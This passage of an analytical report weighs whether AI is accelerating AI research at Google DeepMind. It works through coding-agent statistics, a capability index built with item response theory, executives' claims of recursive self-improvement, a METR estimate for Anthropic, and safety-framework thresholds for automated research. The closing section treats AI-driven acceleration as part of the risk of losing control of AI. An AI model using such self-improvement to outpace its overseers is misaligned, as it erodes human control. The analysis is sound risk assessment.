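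That calculation assumes that engineers notice every failure and that the 74 tasks resemble ordinary work. There is some reason to doubt the second assumption, because Argon solved about half of the tasks, yet agents produced only 11.9% of real changes in September. Real tasks may be less clearly described. Engineers may also have done much of September's work with older models, since Argon was reaching only selected users at the end of that month.

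Google also surveyed twelve research leaders. They can see whether whole projects are finishing sooner, which can't be seen in a log of code changes. But twelve is a small sample. If one in ten research leaders disagreed with the rest, a random sample of twelve would include none of those who disagreed about 28% of the time. The twelve would also have to estimate how long their projects would have taken without AI, and the developers whom Becker and colleagues studied got even the direction of the effect wrong for their own tasks.

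### From faster coding to faster AI progress

An AI laboratory makes progress by testing ideas. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model is trained, writes the code, trains a small model to see whether the change helps, studies the results and decides what to try next. Occasionally, the laboratory combines the successful changes in one very large training run.

In a hypothetical example, one round of research takes 20 working days, with four for writing code, ten for the training run, three for analysis and three for discussion. If AI halves the coding time, the round takes 18 days and the researcher completes 11% more rounds in a year. If AI makes coding instantaneous, the researcher completes 25% more.

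Even these gains depend on chips being available when the code is ready. If the laboratory's chips are in use around the clock, researchers who write code faster will wait longer for their turn. This dependence on chips is the biggest difference between AI research and most software engineering at Google, where a test run costs little compared with the engineer's pay.

Economists often describe such a situation with two inputs that multiply:

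progress = (research labour)^*a* × (computing for experiments)^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a* sets how much labour matters compared with computing. Nobody knows its true value, so this example assumes it is one half. If coding is 30% of researchers' work and AI makes it twice as fast, the same people do 18% more work. With the same computing, progress then rises by only about 8%. Computing could also be a hard limit, in which case extra labour without extra chips would not speed up progress at all.

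AI can also make better use of the chips. Suppose 40% of experiments are wasted because of bugs or poor design, and agents cut this to 20%. The number of useful experiments the laboratory gets from the same machines then rises by a third, which raises progress by about 15% in the formula above. That is nearly twice the gain from coding twice as fast, and it would barely change the share of code written by AI. So a laboratory could get most of its benefit from AI in ways that Google's coding figures don't measure.

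Some evidence from other sciences suggests that faster work at one stage creates a queue at the next. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic researchers, combines 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time into more research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would leave time for about 21% more work. But the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of demand for checking AI's output.

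These are self-reports from scientists in many fields, so the seven hours may well be too high. The backlog is more informative. Chemists have to wait for laboratory time and AI researchers for chips, so having more ideas doesn't help much until someone can test them. AI researchers do have one advantage, because agents can run their experiments from start to finish on a computer.

### The General Capability Index

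To get around these difficulties, Google looked at the end result. If AI were speeding up the whole process, Google's models should be improving faster than they used to. Google DeepMind combined results for 123 models on 92 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a General Capability Index, and found that the index had risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month.

An average of test scores wouldn't work over several years, because models reach nearly 100% on old tests while new tests are too hard for old models. A full table of 123 models and 92 benchmarks would have 11,316 scores, and many of the combinations would be uninformative even if someone had run them. Indices of this kind therefore usually borrow a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and chooses the values that best fit the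 scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The number *k* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models' results connect the tests they took.

#### What counts as steady

The formula also means that similar gains in capability can correspond to very different gains in benchmark score. With *k* equal to 1, a model that goes from 10% to 60% on a benchmark gains 2.6 points of capability. One that goes from 80% to 98% gains 2.5 points, although its score rises by 18 percentage points instead of 50. If Google's index uses this scale, a gain of 0.1 points a month would take a model from 50% to about 77% on a given benchmark in a year.

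On a different scale, the same models' progress could appear to be accelerating. If every 0.1 points let a model complete tasks that are 10% longer, a model that can handle one-hour tasks today could handle three-hour tasks in a year and ten-hour tasks in two. The index would rise in a straight line, but task length would grow by two hours in the first year and nearly seven in the second. Both scales are valid, though someone who wants to know whether AI can take over a researcher's week-long project might reasonably prefer hours.

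The choice of scale matters less if the speedup is sudden. If the pace of progress doubled from one month to the next, the line would bend there on any smooth scale, because stretching the axis affects the months just before and after almost equally. But a change of scale can hide a gradual acceleration over several years, or make one appear. Google's steady line is therefore decent evidence against an abrupt change before autumn 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow one.

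It could also miss a moderate change that had only just begun. At 0.1 points a month, seven months of progress adds 0.7 points. A pace 30% higher would have added 0.91 points, and double the pace would have added 1.4. If individual models typically land 0.3 points above or below the line (an invented figure), the doubling would stand out in a single new model, but the 30% increase wouldn't.

#### How AI's help could leave the line straight

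A steady line would show that AI contributed nothing only if progress had stayed equally hard and the laboratory's other resources had not changed, and neither is likely. Codreanu and colleagues mention economists' long-standing concern that ideas are getting harder to find, so that each advance takes more research than the last.

At Google's pace, the index rises by 1.2 points a year. Suppose the laboratory has to do 30% more research each year to keep up that pace. If new staff and chips provide 15% more, AI has to provide a further 13% (1.3/1.15 ≈ 1.13). Without AI, the index would have risen by 1.06 points instead of 1.2. Google's report that progress had not accelerated would therefore be consistent with its researchers' reports that AI had made them faster.

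New chips and staff could also explain the trend. The News International reports that Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. If new chips and staff had provided the full 30%, AI would have contributed nothing, but the index would look the same.

To find out whether AI has sped up AI development at DeepMind, Google would need a second kind of measurement, such as how much researcher time and computing it takes to reach a fixed target with and without current agents. METR's pilot, which compared two generations of models on a fixed research task, was a small step in that direction.

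### Why was Argon above the trend?

Argon scored higher on the index than the trend predicted. Each 0.1 points above the trend equals a month of progress at the usual pace. Google attributed the higher score to more computing and more investment in the organisation. That explanation is plausible, but the start of an acceleration would also produce a score above the trend.

Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, also measured a large jump. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the Flash class, released more than seven months earlier. But Google kept improving its smaller models in the meantime, and Argon scored only 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so much of the 23-point rise came before Argon.

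Argon's score equalled that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and catching up with a competitor is usually easier than leading, since others have already shown what is possible. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's troubles before its change of leadership that August. If bad organisation had been holding back the models, fixing it could produce a jump without any help from AI.

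Artificial Analysis also found that Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, 2.3 times as many as GPT-6 Astra. Models can often improve their answers by working on them for longer, so some of Argon's score may come from the computing it does while answering. That would support Google's explanation, although comparing Argon with a competitor's model doesn't show how it differs from earlier Gemini models.

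The next few large models should make the cause clearer. A one-time increase in computing or a better organisation would lift Google's models above the earlier trend, but they would then improve at about the old pace. If AI is speeding up development, the gap would grow with each model, though faster growth in computing could have the same effect.

### Kavukcuoglu on recursive self-improvement

According to *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind in August 2026. In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases.

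*Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as techniques that let AI systems contribute to later versions of themselves. 羅 gives writing code, designing experiments and analysing test results as examples, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds generating training data and tuning settings. These accounts of the interview describe something more limited than an AI that rewrites itself without help and gets more capable each time, which the term can suggest. Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would keep people in charge of it.

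By this definition, a laboratory where AI writes three-quarters of the code is already practising recursive self-improvement, even if it is not developing AI any faster. This loop can run at a constant pace. For example, if each new model makes research 10% more productive, but the next model takes 10% more research to build, new models will arrive at the same intervals as before.

#### Can both statements be true?

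They cover different periods, which is probably the most important difference. Google's coding figures end in September. Argon can't have done much to speed up most of its own development, because it didn't exist yet, but it could help with later models. Pichai described a steep inflection point after Google's developers got Argon, and the number of changelists probably rose by 30% in the first four weeks. If the pace of AI progress had doubled at the beginning of October, the index would have been only about 0.2 points above its previous trend by the time of Kavukcuoglu's interview, and no report written in October could have included that.

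"Major factor" and "significant acceleration" are also different claims. For example, a laboratory might double its computing and use AI to get 25% more out of each chip and researcher. It would then make 2.5 times as much progress as before, and would lose a fifth of that without AI. One person might call that a major factor, while another might think computing explains most of the improvement.

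Google's report attributes Argon's unusually high score to computing and the organisation, while Kavukcuoglu counted AI's own contribution among the main reasons for gains that presumably included Argon's. These explanations conflict to some extent if they are about the same model. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking mostly of the later models, or Google may count the cost of running agents as part of its investment. The published accounts of the interview don't include a number that would help decide.

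The faster releases are weaker evidence of a speedup than they may seem. Faisal counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. According to 羅, Carbon is for difficult problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen is for speed on everyday tasks, and Neon is in between. These are versions of one generation for different uses, so the four releases don't represent four successive advances. Some may also have been late, since they followed months of missed deadlines.

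Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. If so, this could matter more than the amount of code they write, because an agent that decides which experiments to run can waste expensive chips or use them better than people do. Neither effect would show up in a count of code changes.

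Google also has reasons to like both statements. A finding of no significant acceleration makes its models look less dangerous, and talk of self-improving models makes the company look competitive. The report deserves more weight for the period up to September because it gives measurements that someone could in principle check. The evidence for October and November is mainly Kavukcuoglu's word, along with Pichai's figures on changelists and rollbacks. All of this is consistent with a modest speedup that grew after Argon arrived, but also with good progress in the autumn that had more to do with chips and management.

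### A different result at Anthropic

Outside researchers reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

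If AI caused just over half of a doubling, it alone made progress about 50% faster. That effect would be much larger than any Google has reported for its own laboratory. But the estimate is uncertain, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The difference between the two laboratories may have been real. Some Google engineers preferred Anthropic's coding agent to the company's own tools, and Pichai admitted in July that Google had to do better at coding. A laboratory with weaker agents would get less help from them. If that explains the difference, Google might see a similar acceleration some months later, now that its models have improved.

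Google's and METR's results may also be closer than they look. The lower end of METR's interval is a pace 30% above the old one. On Google's index, that would be 0.13 points a month instead of 0.1, an increase that could easily go unnoticed for most of a year. A true doubling at Google over the same period would be much harder to miss. METR also used a different index, and a gradual acceleration can look different on another scale.

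### Google's thresholds for automated research

Google's safety framework sets out which AI capabilities would call for stronger precautions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine learning research as one of four risk areas, along with cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The concern is that a model able to speed up AI research could bring dangerous capabilities before people can prepare for them.

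The framework's September 2025 version had two thresholds for AI development. A model reaches the acceleration threshold if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. The Argon report is structured differently and treats research automation as part of the risk of losing control of AI, but its two findings closely match the older thresholds. Argon would have reached neither, because there was no significant acceleration overall and people were still involved in 88% of code changes.

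Google can only be confident that it has reached the acceleration threshold after the fact, because a model has to speed up research, the research has to produce better models, and those models have to score visibly above the trend. By then the faster pace may have lasted many months. The threshold also doesn't count help from AI that only offsets the growing difficulty of research, so a laboratory could become very dependent on its agents without reaching it.

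The automation threshold could come even later, because a model could greatly speed up a research team before fully automating its work. If the model did 90% of the work almost instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the team could work up to ten times as fast, provided it had enough chips.
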